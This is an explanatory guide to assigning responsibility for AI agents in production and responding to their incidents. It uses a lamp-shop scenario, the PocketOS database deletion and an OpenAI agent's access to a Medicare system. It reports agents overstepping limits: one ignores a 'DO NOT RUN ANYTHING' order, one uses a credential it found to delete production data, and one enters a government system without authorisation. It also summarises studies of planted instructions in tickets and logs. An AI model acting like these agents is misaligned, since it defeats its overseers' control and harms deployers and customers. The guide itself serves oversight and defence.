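| Having had the power to prevent it | Shop | It could have built a refund tool that accepts only the open complaint's order |
| Bearing the cost | Customer with the broken lamp | The customer has neither a working lamp nor the money |

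The shop will probably pay in the end, but only if the customer writes again.

Academic definitions of accountability vary just as much. Cranefield and Oren mention a review that found 113 conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on how it applies to non-governmental organisations. They also describe four remedies people expect after a failure: correcting the error, penalising whoever was responsible, compensating for harm and preventing a repeat. If the shop sends the right J. Patel $40 and closes the case, it has corrected the error, but the agent can still confuse the next two customers who share a name.

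### Five roles inside the deployer

Responsibility also has to be divided among the shop's own staff. A deployer whose agent can write to production needs people in five roles.

| Role | Responsible for | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Whether the agent should issue refunds at all, and how many errors are tolerable | Narrow the agent's task, pay clerks to take it over, or end the project |
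| Technical owner | The agent's instructions, tools and tests | Change them, return to an earlier version, or switch the agent off |
| Access granter | The credentials the agent holds | Refuse a request for access, narrow a scope, or revoke a token |
| Approver | The actions that a gate holds for review | See the exact change, reject it, or take longer over it |
| On-call responder | Limiting the damage when something goes wrong | Stop the agent at any hour without asking permission |

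An agent may not stop when told to. Crane describes a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug. The responder therefore needs a control outside the model, such as a switch that revokes the agent's credential or shuts down the software that sends its tool calls. The responder also needs access to the email queue and pending refunds, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel requests it has already sent.

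An agent running day and night needs cover for 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. A company that cannot afford this can hold the agent's overnight writes until somebody arrives in the morning.

In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. The business owner and the access granter should still be different people if possible, because the business owner wants the agent to get more done, and giving it a broad credential is the easiest way to do that.

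### Owners who cannot intervene

Naming an owner does little good if that person has no time to do the job. Suppose the shop makes a clerk the approver, and a proper review takes eight minutes. The clerk can do 60 reviews in an eight-hour day. If the gate sends 240, the clerk has two minutes for each and will probably approve most of them. When one turns out to be wrong, the clerk's name will be in the log, although the manager who set the workload could have prevented the error more easily. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

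An owner can also lack the authority to stop the agent. If an agent is issuing three wrong $40 refunds a minute and the responder has to wait 45 minutes for a director's permission to stop it, the shop loses another $5,400. The shop can check whether its responder has that authority by asking them to stop the agent on a quiet afternoon and timing how long it takes.

But Cranefield and Oren cite research finding that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. An owner who is blamed for one bad refund but gets no credit for 1,000 fast ones has good reason to send everything for review, which would overload the approver again.

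In ten interviews that Elsayed and Jones conducted with AI governance practitioners and experts, one of the main fears was of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down. One interviewee asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" They had in mind a chain that crosses company boundaries, where one company's agent deals with another's, which may in turn reach a fourth or fifth company's systems without the first company's authorisation. The shop's responder can stop the shop's agent, but not a supplier's agent that has already accepted a task from it. The practitioners wanted dependency graphs, which map the tools and agents that each agent can reach directly or through others.

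In the accompanying survey of 370 executives, 76.1% rated transparent audit trails critical or highly critical to trusting agents' decisions. The interviews are better evidence of what worries these professionals than of how often ownership fails. Elsayed and Jones don't count how many interviewees shared each fear about ownership. They also thank experts at Credo AI, their employer, for insights that significantly informed the work, so some of the views may be the company's.

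### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published guidance on dividing up these responsibilities, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and the digital ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable". Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

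The framework covers four areas. The first is assessing and limiting risks before deployment by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's access. The second is making humans "meaningfully accountable". The third is technical controls, testing and monitoring. The fourth is giving users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

In the second area, IMDA holds that the organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It gives an example of how an organisation might divide the work. Senior leaders set goals, permitted uses and escalation procedures. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the policies and report problems.

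This division of work is sensible, but it does not guarantee that each agent has a named owner. Under the framework, an agent's identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent can't be held accountable, and naming a department doesn't identify a person to contact at any hour, so a deployer could follow this guidance and still have nobody in particular to call.

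On approvals, IMDA recommends blocking actions by default when the human supervisors are unreachable, and asking for a written justification before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything or that the agent is rarely wrong.

Several of the 15 case studies in the May version show how organisations have assigned these roles. PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, uses an agent system to draft sections of internal reports. An owner is accountable for the system's use, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. None of these agents changes a live database, so the arrangement hasn't been tested by a deletion.

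Dayos, an automation company, gives its IT support agent more freedom. The company scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | The agent, once the user who made the request confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Failed connection between systems | An engineer, who must approve the agent's proposed fix |
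| 10% | Change to production or security settings | Staff only; the agent does not touch these |

Terminal 3, a data privacy company, gives one owner unusually direct control. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential that lists the employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director is both the business owner and the person who grants access, but has to set the limits again each month, so they can't go out of date unnoticed.

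MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default lets an agent built into a vendor's software act only within that vendor's products. MSD therefore has less need to work out which of two vendors caused an error when an agent from one changes data in the other's system.

The companies in these four cases describe their own arrangements, and none reports an error rate or an incident that tested who was responsible. The cases are useful as designs to copy, but they don't show that the designs work.

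In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the American Bar Association (ABA) expects lawyers to use the technology competently, protect confidential information, supervise the work and verify the output as appropriate (cited in Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026, *Redrawing the AI Map*). The ABA and IMDA both leave responsibility with whoever uses the AI, but the ABA addresses individual lawyers, who can face discipline, while IMDA addresses organisations, which can spread the work across several teams.

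The professional model makes it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. But it requires that person to be able to check the work, which is realistic for a legal brief but not for 4,000 tool calls a day. No licensed professional is responsible for a refund agent, so the shop has to create a similar role by naming an owner and giving that person the authority to stop the agent.

### Rules that nobody owns

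Some of the rules an agent follows may have no owner, even if the agent itself does. Suppose the shop's returns policy requires a photograph for any damage claim over $50. During the Christmas rush, a clerk adds a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to accept regular customers' claims without a photograph. The clerk leaves in January. In March the shop tightens its policy and updates the order system, but nobody remembers the extra line, and the agent keeps paying regular customers' claims without photographs.

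Hydari and Muzaffar call this problem rule debt. It builds up when a company's decision rules move out of formal systems, where approval steps and logs control them, and into informal instructions to agents. The informal rules have no owner, version history or test record, and nobody compares them with the official policy. The company is still responsible for the resulting decisions. It is a debt because someone eventually has to find every such rule, test it and reconcile it with the policy. If ten agents each have a copy of the same 12 informal rules, there are 120 copies to check whenever the policy changes.

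The paper is theoretical and has no data on how common rule debt is. IMDA gives some support for the mechanism, noting that users tend to define safeguards inconsistently when they write them into prompts, whereas an organisation can consistently define and enforce controls in the system.

The shop can avoid much of the debt by building exact rules into its tools. For example, the refund tool can refuse a claim over $50 without a photograph, regardless of the standing instruction. A less exact rule, such as "be generous to customers who have waited a long time", has to stay in the instruction. The shop can keep one shared copy of such rules, record who added each line and why, and give temporary exceptions an end date.

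### Who was to blame at PocketOS

After the PocketOS deletion, different people blamed PocketOS, Cursor, the Claude model and Railway. There is a reasonable case against each.

PocketOS can be blamed for leaving a token with access to its whole Railway account in a file that a coding agent could read, and for having no recent backup of its own elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* also attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production.

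Crane had an answer for critics of that kind, which Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes: "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is a weak defence, since the agent could find the token only because PocketOS ran it where the token was stored. Crane has a better one in his claim that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. (The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as the "deployer", but that describes its role and is not a finding of fault.)

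The case against Cursor rests on what it advertised. According to Crane, its documentation says its guardrails "can stop" tool calls that might destroy production environments. He had also written safety rules for the project, and he argues that his setup was exactly what such companies tell developers to use. A customer who has done this can fairly expect the product to pause before deleting a storage volume. But "can stop" is not a promise to stop every destructive call, and to do that Cursor would have to recognise destructive requests to any hosting company's API.

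The token and the API had been dangerous for some time, but no data disappeared until the model guessed and sent a request that nobody had asked for. It could have stopped and asked Crane instead. He was using Anthropic's flagship model, so nobody could tell him that he should have paid for a better one. A model can't repair, explain or pay for anything, so blaming it amounts to a complaint against Anthropic, which can make such guesses rarer through training but can't rule them out. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post.

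Railway's API immediately deleted data that its dashboard would have kept for 48 hours. Crane adds that on the day before the deletion, Railway had been promoting its MCP server to users of coding agents. The PocketOS agent didn't use that server, but the promotion shows that Railway expected agents to manage its customers' systems. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API operation eleven days before the deletion. In Railway's defence, the request carried a valid token, and customers' scripts relied on the API to carry out such requests immediately. Tom's Hardware thought that Railway appeared to admit some culpability in its account.

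All four parties contributed to the loss, so asking who caused it does little to settle who should be responsible. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed asking instead who could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost.

| Party | Precaution | Cost | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Delete the token after use | A few minutes, for someone who knows the danger | Prevents it |
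| PocketOS | Copy the database to another company's storage every night | Some setup work and a small monthly bill | Limits it to a day's data |
| Cursor | Ask before using a credential the user didn't supply | More interruptions for every user | Prevents it if the user reads the request |
| Anthropic | Train the model to ask when it is unsure | High, with no guarantee | Makes it less likely |
| Railway | Extend the 48-hour delay to the API | Engineering work, two days' extra storage and changes to some customers' scripts | Makes the deletion reversible |

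Railway was probably the party best placed to prevent this loss. It knew what its tokens could do, already had the delay in its dashboard, and added it to the API within days of the incident. Crane didn't know that he needed to delete the token, and every other Railway customer with a forgotten token would have to delete theirs too, so that precaution would cost more than it first appears to. Suppose adding the delay to the API cost Railway $20,000, and 10,000 customers would otherwise each spend an hour, worth $50, checking their tokens. The customers' precautions would cost $500,000, 25 times as much, and some customers would still miss a token.

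Railway should not necessarily pay for the whole loss. If hosting companies covered every such loss, their customers would have less reason to protect tokens or keep backups. PocketOS could also easily have kept a nightly copy of its data, which would have protected it against many other failures.

Crane and the car rental firms bore most of the loss and had to rebuild what bookings they could by hand. The rental firms had the least power to prevent the deletion, because they had chosen neither Railway nor Cursor. Before the data came back, Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. How a court would rule on a claim over the deletion is a separate question from who could have prevented it.

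### Contracts, service terms and insurance

A contract can settle in advance who will pay for an agent's error. According to Hydari and Muzaffar, a company can shift responsibility for AI output through warranties, certification, contract terms or insurance, but some responsibility stays with the company for legal, professional or practical reasons. They also expect companies to keep control of work that is expensive to check.

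The shop could, for example, buy a service that reads order numbers from customers' emails. The shop can easily check each number against its own database, so the vendor could reasonably agree to pay for mistakes. But the shop can't easily check a judgement that a customer lied about a broken lamp, and an honest customer accused of fraud will blame the shop, whichever company's software made the error.

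IMDA advises deployers to settle obligations on security, performance and data protection in their contracts. Deployers should also ask vendors for narrowly scoped API keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a vendor can't offer these, the deployer should consider another product or limit the agent's use, for example by withholding sensitive data.

Besides money, a deployer can negotiate for guaranteed response times, access to logs after an incident, and notice before the vendor changes the model. A guaranteed one-hour response to lost data might have been worth more to Crane than a refund of his hosting fees, since most of the two days before PocketOS got its data back were spent reaching the right person. In his post, he called for hosting companies to publish commitments on recovery.

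A small customer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. These commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, exclude lost profits and make the customer responsible for whatever happens under its credentials. Under such terms, a company in PocketOS's position would bear most of the loss even if its hosting company could have prevented it more cheaply. Model developers often promise business customers protection against copyright claims, but that protection doesn't cover a deleted database.

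Suppose the shop pays its agent provider $500 a month under such a limit, and its insurance covers up to $1 million after the shop pays the first $25,000. The agent then wrecks the order table, at a cost of $2 million.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent provider, up to 12 months' fees | $6,000 |
| Insurer, up to the policy limit | $1,000,000 |
| Shop | $994,000 |

The insurer bears its share only if the policy covers the event. A cyber policy may cover an attack or a failure of the insured company's systems, but an agent that deletes data with a valid credential may not clearly fit either description. General liability policies often exclude lost data. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to those policies, drafted by Verisk, a company that writes insurance forms. A deployer can describe the PocketOS deletion to its insurer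 and ask for written confirmation that its policy would cover a similar event.

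## Responding to an incident

Contracts and insurance settle who pays for an agent's error, often months later. The amount depends partly on what the deployer does in the first hour.

Suppose the lamp shop also runs a pricing agent. Every afternoon the agent reads a supplier's price file, updates the shop's price table and emails customers who have saved a product that is now cheaper. One Tuesday the supplier changes the file without warning, and the column headed "price" now holds wholesale prices instead of retail ones. From 14:00 the agent writes 30 wrong prices a minute, and an $80 lamp goes on sale for $48. By the time someone stops the agent at 14:40, it has mispriced 1,200 products and emailed 600 customers about a bargain, and 90 customers have bought something.

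### The stages and who decides

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance, known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It divides the work into six functions: Govern, Identify and Protect for preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover for the response itself. Under this guidance, staff should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, whereas the 2012 version left them for a review at the end.

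The guidance leaves out step-by-step instructions because these change too often and vary too much between organisations. A deployer therefore has to write its own procedure for stopping an agent.

The shop also has to decide what counts as an incident. Nelson and colleagues cover only cybersecurity, and their examples all involve attackers. The definition they use requires harm to information "without lawful authority" or a breach of law or policy. The pricing agent had authority to change prices, and nobody attacked the shop. The shop's criteria should classify a harmful error by an authorised agent as an incident, or staff may spend half an hour arguing about who is responsible for it.

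| Stage | In the example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Confirm that the prices are wrong and declare an incident | On-call responder |
| Severity | Estimate the loss and how fast it is growing | On-call responder, who calls the business owner if it could pass $5,000 |
| Containment | Stop the emails, the price changes and the sales | On-call responder, without asking permission |
| Investigation | Establish what happened and why | Technical owner |
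| Recovery | Correct the prices and settle the 90 orders | Technical owner for the data, business owner for the orders |
| Notice | Write to customers and the supplier | Business owner, with legal advice |
| Review | Find out what let the error through | A manager who does not run the agent |
| Return to service | Test the agent and issue new credentials | Business owner and access granter together |

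Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may reserve the right to decide on drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service. The shop can authorize the responder in advance to stop the pricing agent, since pausing a price update by mistake does little harm.

### Noticing the error and judging its severity

At 14:12 a customer emails to ask whether the lamp's $48 price is a mistake. The shop's second agent, which handles support, looks up the lamp in the same price table and confirms the price. The first agent's error therefore goes unnoticed for another 19 minutes, until a clerk spots it at 14:31. The responder compares a few prices with the previous day's and declares an incident at 14:36.

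An alarm could have alerted staff to the error sooner. Suppose the shop's software raises an alarm after 50 price cuts of more than 20% within ten minutes. At 30 wrong prices a minute, the alarm sounds before 14:02. If staff still need nine minutes to confirm the error and stop the agent, the agent writes about 330 wrong prices and sends about 165 emails. If the alarm pauses the agent automatically, the agent writes about 50 wrong prices and sends about 25 emails. A genuine sale would also set off this alarm, so staff would have to register planned promotions beforehand.

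Nelson and colleagues suggest judging severity by factors such as how critical the system is, how the incident affects operations and data, and whether the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. The 90 orders have cost the shop about $32 each, or $2,880. The loss is modest but growing by $4,320 an hour, and it will reach $19,200 if every customer who received an email buys one lamp. The responder therefore calls the business owner.

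### What keeps running when the model stops

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. Switching off the language model stops it from generating new steps, but other software may still be carrying out earlier ones.

| What keeps running | In the example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | 240 more emails waiting at the email service | Pause the queue |
| Scheduled tasks | An upload of all prices to an online marketplace at 15:00 | Disable the schedule |
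| Other agents | The support agent, which quotes the wrong prices | Send questions about prices to a clerk |
| Live tokens | A database token valid until 15:20 | Revoke it and close open connections |

If the responder stops only the model, the queue goes on sending 15 emails a minute until 14:56, and four minutes later the marketplace copies the wrong prices. Revoking a token may not block access immediately, because some services check only the token's signature and expiry time and so accept it until it expires. In PostgreSQL, barring an account from logging in doesn't close its open connections.

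The responder should first pause outgoing messages, because they are the hardest to undo, and then revoke the agent's credentials, including any it gave to other agents. *My AI Agent Ran a Dangerous Command*, an anonymous guide, recommends revoking credentials while leaving the agent's process running, because its memory may hold evidence. Leaving it running is risky if the agent can find another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. Suspending the process preserves the memory and stops the agent from looking for one.

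The responder then copies the logs and the price table and turns off any automatic deletion. Nelson and colleagues treat such data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution. The responder makes the copies before freezing the affected records because freezing changes them, and the investigator will want to see them as the agent left them.

Finally, the responder takes the 1,200 products off sale and holds the 90 orders at the warehouse. If the copying takes two minutes, the delay costs about $144 in underpriced sales, so a second person should start the freeze as soon as the price table is safe. If these products normally bring in $300 an hour, the shop loses that income until it corrects the prices, but it stops losing $4,320 an hour. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure will last. The responder can set an end time for the freeze so that nobody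 forgets to put the products back on sale.

### The harm in a sudden stop

Cutting an agent off can leave its work half done. If the pricing agent changes the prices of a lamp and a lamp-and-bulb bundle in two separate writes, stopping it between them can leave the bundle cheaper than the lamp alone. If it makes both changes in one database transaction, closing the connection before the transaction finishes makes the database discard both.

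Revoking an agent's credentials is more dangerous when several companies are involved. If a travel company's agent has found no car for a customer and is about to refund their $300, revoking its credentials also stops the refund.

A gentler method is to refuse new tool calls but give the current one up to 30 seconds to finish. For the pricing agent, this means at most 15 more wrong prices. For an agent deleting a database, 30 seconds is too long, since Crane said the whole PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The shop should decide beforehand which agents get the gentle stop. After either kind of stop, the responder checks the audit trail for requests without a recorded response and queries each service to find out what happened to them.

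### Finding the cause and correcting the prices

The technical owner uses the audit trail to work out the sequence of events. The agent read the new file correctly, but the meaning of "price" had changed. The price tool accepted a 40% cut, and the emails went out as soon as each price fell.

Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who search only superficially can underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. In this case, the technical owner should check whether other suppliers have changed their files, whether any other program reads this file, and what the support agent told customers that afternoon. At least one customer has written confirmation of the $48 price.

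The shop corrects only the affected prices, using a copy of the price table from before 14:00. The guidance recommends checking a backup before using it and the restored system before reopening it. Someone who knows the products should look through a sample, because a price can be valid data and still be wrong.

The business owner then decides what to do about the orders. Honouring all 90 costs $2,880. Cancelling them saves that money but takes clerks' time and annoys 90 customers, and the shop may not have a legal right to cancel.

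### An agent that handles its own incident

The pricing agent was running during every wrong write, so it could in principle have detected the first one. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, ICML 2026) describes a framework in which an agent detects and repairs its own incidents.

Each AIR rule has three parts, which a person writes in plain English. The trigger names the tool that activates the rule, the check describes the condition that counts as an incident, and the remedy lists what to do about it. In one example, the trigger is the tool that runs Python code, and the condition is that a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected directory. The remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive file is exposed.

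After each tool call, AIR finds the rules with a matching trigger, and the agent examines its surroundings and recent steps to judge whether a rule's check is true. If so, the agent carries out the rule's remedy with its own tools and ends the original task. It then writes a new guardrail rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. Before each new step, the agent compares its plan with the guardrail rules, and AIR blocks any plan that matches.

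Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all running on GPT-5. The first wrote and ran code, the second controlled a simulated household robot, and the third used a web browser. The table adds up their results by category, counting only tasks in which an incident occurred.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 535 (94%) |
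| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

These totals support the abstract's claim of success rates above 90%, but not the introduction's claim that repair and prevention consistently exceeded 95%. For the code agent, repair did not apply in 18 of the 25 risk categories, because nothing could reverse the harm.

AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. But the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks, so those tasks tested AIR less thoroughly. Even if all 85 tasks had been full tests, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 3.5%. AIR ends the task after a repair, so at that rate a shop with 1,000 complaints a day could have up to 35 of them left unfinished.

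The checks also made safe tasks take 44% longer for the robot (40 seconds instead of 27) and 40% longer for the browser agent. Depending on their type, the agents needed an average of 7 to 12 seconds to recognise a problem and 11 to 26 seconds to repair it, much less than the 36 minutes the shop took to declare an incident.

Removing the written remedies from AIR lowered the robot's repair rate from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. Repairs also took about 30% longer. The 98% excludes three browser incidents that AIR never detected. Including them lowers the rate to 91%, so the written remedies still help, but by less than the comparison suggests.

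The researchers tested the guardrail rules by running the same sample of tasks three times, keeping the rules from each round for the next. The code agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0, the robot's from 67 to 5 to 2, and the browser agent's from 8 to 1 to 0. The code agent needed only nine rules, so each rule must have covered several similar tasks. Because the tasks were the same in every round, the results are stronger evidence that the rules prevent repeat incidents than that they prevent new kinds. The paper doesn't report how often the new rules blocked legitimate work.

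### When the confused agent is also the judge

In AIR, the agent that caused an incident also decides whether one has occurred. Suppose the shop writes a rule to check whether "a product's price differs from the supplier's retail price". The pricing agent still mistakes the $48 in the file for a retail price, so it compares this with its own $48 and finds nothing wrong, even if it repeats the check 1,200 times.

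The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of error. In many of the tasks, an agent received an instruction to do something recognisably dangerous, such as putting a fork in a microwave, and then a rule that directed its attention to the danger. Such a rule can work when an agent has overlooked a harm, but it is less likely to help when the agent is wrong about the facts.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning. They suggest that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person, but a confused agent may still report high confidence. A check that uses ordinary software and an independent source would be more reliable. For example, the shop's software could compare each new price with the previous day's, without having to interpret what the supplier meant.

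Having the agent repair its own damage also conflicts with containment. The agent needs working credentials to restore the prices, but revoking those credentials is one of the responder's first steps. The shop could give a separate repair tool permission only to restore earlier prices.

Having a model write the AIR rules saves effort but makes them less reliable. With rules written by GPT-5, detection rates ranged from 85% to 96%. Some rules were too narrow, and others included impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. The technical owner should review each rule before it can change production data.

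### Who should repair production

A different agent could do the repair, so that the agent that made the error doesn't have to evaluate itself. The main argument for this is speed. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers (2025)* describes experiments with Nissist, an AI assistant that turns troubleshooting guides and past incidents into steps for on-call engineers. Nissist cut the time to bring an incident under control by 99% for simple incidents and 95% for hard ones. But engineers were using the assistant, so the result is more direct evidence for giving people better help than for removing them.

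*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale (2026)* describes agents that repair large computer networks. Fixed checks examine every plan before it runs, several model runs must agree on critical decisions, and the system can automatically reverse a repair. The paper reports no critical incidents and no action that spread beyond its predicted blast radius. This design suits network repairs when the system can restore an earlier configuration, but a wrong email or refund can't be undone that way.

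The argument for letting only humans make repairs is that an agent that misjudges an incident can make it worse. Addington, of California State University Long Beach, warns that a mistaken agent could isolate a domain controller, the server that handles logins for a whole company, causing a major outage. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata points out that an agent can also compound its first mistake by acting on it further. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, found that leading models acting as security responders were too quick to start containment when some of the evidence was misleading. That study dates from January, and newer models may be more careful.

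People make such mistakes too, including the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume. They can also be slow to repair the damage, as happened at PocketOS.

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* tests a design in which an agent proposes repairs and a separate gate controls whether they run. The study simulated five incidents in which attackers had planted instructions in material such as tickets, logs and tool outputs, and ran 2,250 trials across nine versions of the agent.

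| Measure | No gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which planted instructions succeeded | 64% | 0% |
| Blast-radius score | 0.736 | 0.145 |
| Steps to bring the incident under control | 2.4 | 4.7 |

A gate that checked only the policy and the format of each request still let 4% of the attacks through. The full gate almost doubled the number of steps. If each step took two minutes, the pricing agent would have had nearly five more minutes, enough to set about 140 wrong prices and send 70 emails.

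The study replaced the language model with a simple mock planner to isolate the effect of the gate. The results are good evidence that a gate can stop planted commands, but they don't show whether a real model would diagnose the fault correctly or propose a useful repair.

How much an agent may do alone can depend on the kind of action, as it can when promoting a new agent. tianpan.co's *AI-Assisted Incident Response* (2026) gives an agent more freedom to clear a cache than to take any action that touches a database. At the shop, a responder agent could pause the email queue and take products off sale by itself, because a false alarm would cause only a short delay. It could also draft the corrected price list. A person should approve that list before it reaches the live table, at least until the agent has a long record of correct proposals, because a second wrong price list would be harder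 to correct than the first.

### Telling the people affected

The shop should write first to the 90 customers who placed orders. They need to know what price they paid, whether the shop will honour it, when the lamp will arrive and how to reach a person. The other recipients of the bargain email need only a short correction.

The addresses for the correction should come from the email service's delivery log. The pricing agent wrote 840 emails but only 600 went out, so a correction sent to everyone on the agent's list would confuse the 240 people who never received the first message. A clerk should check the correction and send it through an account that the pricing agent can't use. Someone should also phone the supplier, because other shops may be reading the same file.

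OpenAI's message to the Australian government in 2026 shows how badly notifying an affected party can go wrong. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics system run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event |
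|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team finds and records the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security problem |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it |

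The email usefully described what the agent had reached, stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* criticised the tone, but the timing and the choice of inbox did more harm.

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident before giving notice, because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). An early notice can be wrong, and correcting it reduces trust somewhat. But while OpenAI waited, Services Australia could not protect its system or start its own investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department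 website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 29 September (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026) and accepted that it should have given notice sooner.

Services Australia also contributed to the delay. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to monitor outside reports carefully and take them seriously, but nobody read this one for nearly 36 hours. A sender can reduce the risk of such a delay by phoning a named security contact to confirm that the message has arrived.

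A better approach is to send a short first notice once the basic facts are clear, say what remains unknown and promise an update by a certain time. The shop could do this within an hour or two by telling buyers that their price may be wrong and that it will confirm their order by noon the next day. (The law sets its own deadlines for some kinds of notice.)

### Reviewing the incident without blame

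In a blameless review, the team looks for what allowed an error to happen and do damage, without trying to decide who deserves punishment. Engineers borrowed the practice from fields such as aviation and medicine, where investigators depend on people admitting what they did. A clerk who notices a wrong price may say nothing if they expect trouble for not noticing it sooner.

Nelson and colleagues recommend an after-action report covering the incident, the response and the lessons. They also describe meetings where everyone involved can discuss what happened and how well the response worked. In the report, writing only that "the agent misread the file" is not enough, because agents will misread files again. Each finding should lead to a change, with someone responsible for making it.

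| Finding | Change | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The price tool accepted a 40% cut | Refuse cuts over 20% without a registered promotion | Technical owner |
| Emails went out as soon as prices fell | Hold them for 30 minutes | Business owner |
| The support agent confirmed a wrong price | Send customers who question a price to a clerk | Business owner |
| The responder had to ask for access to the email queue | Grant it permanently | Access granter |

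Sometimes a person has broken a rule. Suppose the price tool already had a 20% limit, but nine days before the incident an engineer had switched it off for a weekend sale. The shop's rules required a colleague's approval and an end date, and the engineer arranged neither.

Reviewers should first ask whether the engineer knew the rule and could realistically have followed it. If the only colleague who could approve was on holiday, or if everyone switches the limit off because it blocks half of all genuine sales, punishing one engineer would leave the cause in place. The better remedy is software that requires the approval and turns the limit back on automatically.

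If the engineer knew the rule, had time to follow it and concealed the change, calling the incident a system failure would be dishonest and unfair to colleagues who follow the rule. A manager should deal with the engineer's conduct in a separate process, with human resources if necessary, while the review covers only what happened and how to prevent it. Nelson and colleagues bring in human resources when someone may have caused an incident intentionally. They give no test for the more common case of a careless shortcut, so the shop has to set its own. It should also tell staff about the exception beforehand, because breaking a promise of complete immunity would discourage honesty more than a clear limit would.

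### Giving the agent its access back

Correct prices are not enough reason to restart the agent, because the same file could arrive again the next afternoon. Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing root causes before a restored system returns to production. The shop can apply this by testing its fix on a staging copy before restarting the agent.

| Test | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Give the agent the changed supplier file 100 times | No wrong price reaches the table |
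| Try other faults, such as a missing column or a different currency | The agent stops and asks |
| Send the price tool a 40% cut directly, without the agent | The tool refuses it |
| Process 300 ordinary price changes | The prices are right, and the new limit blocks few valid changes |
| Use the stop switch during a run | Writes and emails end within a minute |

The replay can't prove that the agent has learned to recognise the problem. Even after 100 runs without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3%. The direct test of the price tool gives more assurance, because the tool's limit applies however the agent interprets the file. Testing ordinary changes also matters, because an agent that refuses every change would pass the other tests.

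The business owner then decides whether the agent is still worth running, and the access granter issues new credentials with a narrower scope. Because both must act, pressure to get prices updated can't by itself restore the old access. The agent might draft changes for a clerk in its first week, then make up to 50 changes a day in its second, without sending any emails.

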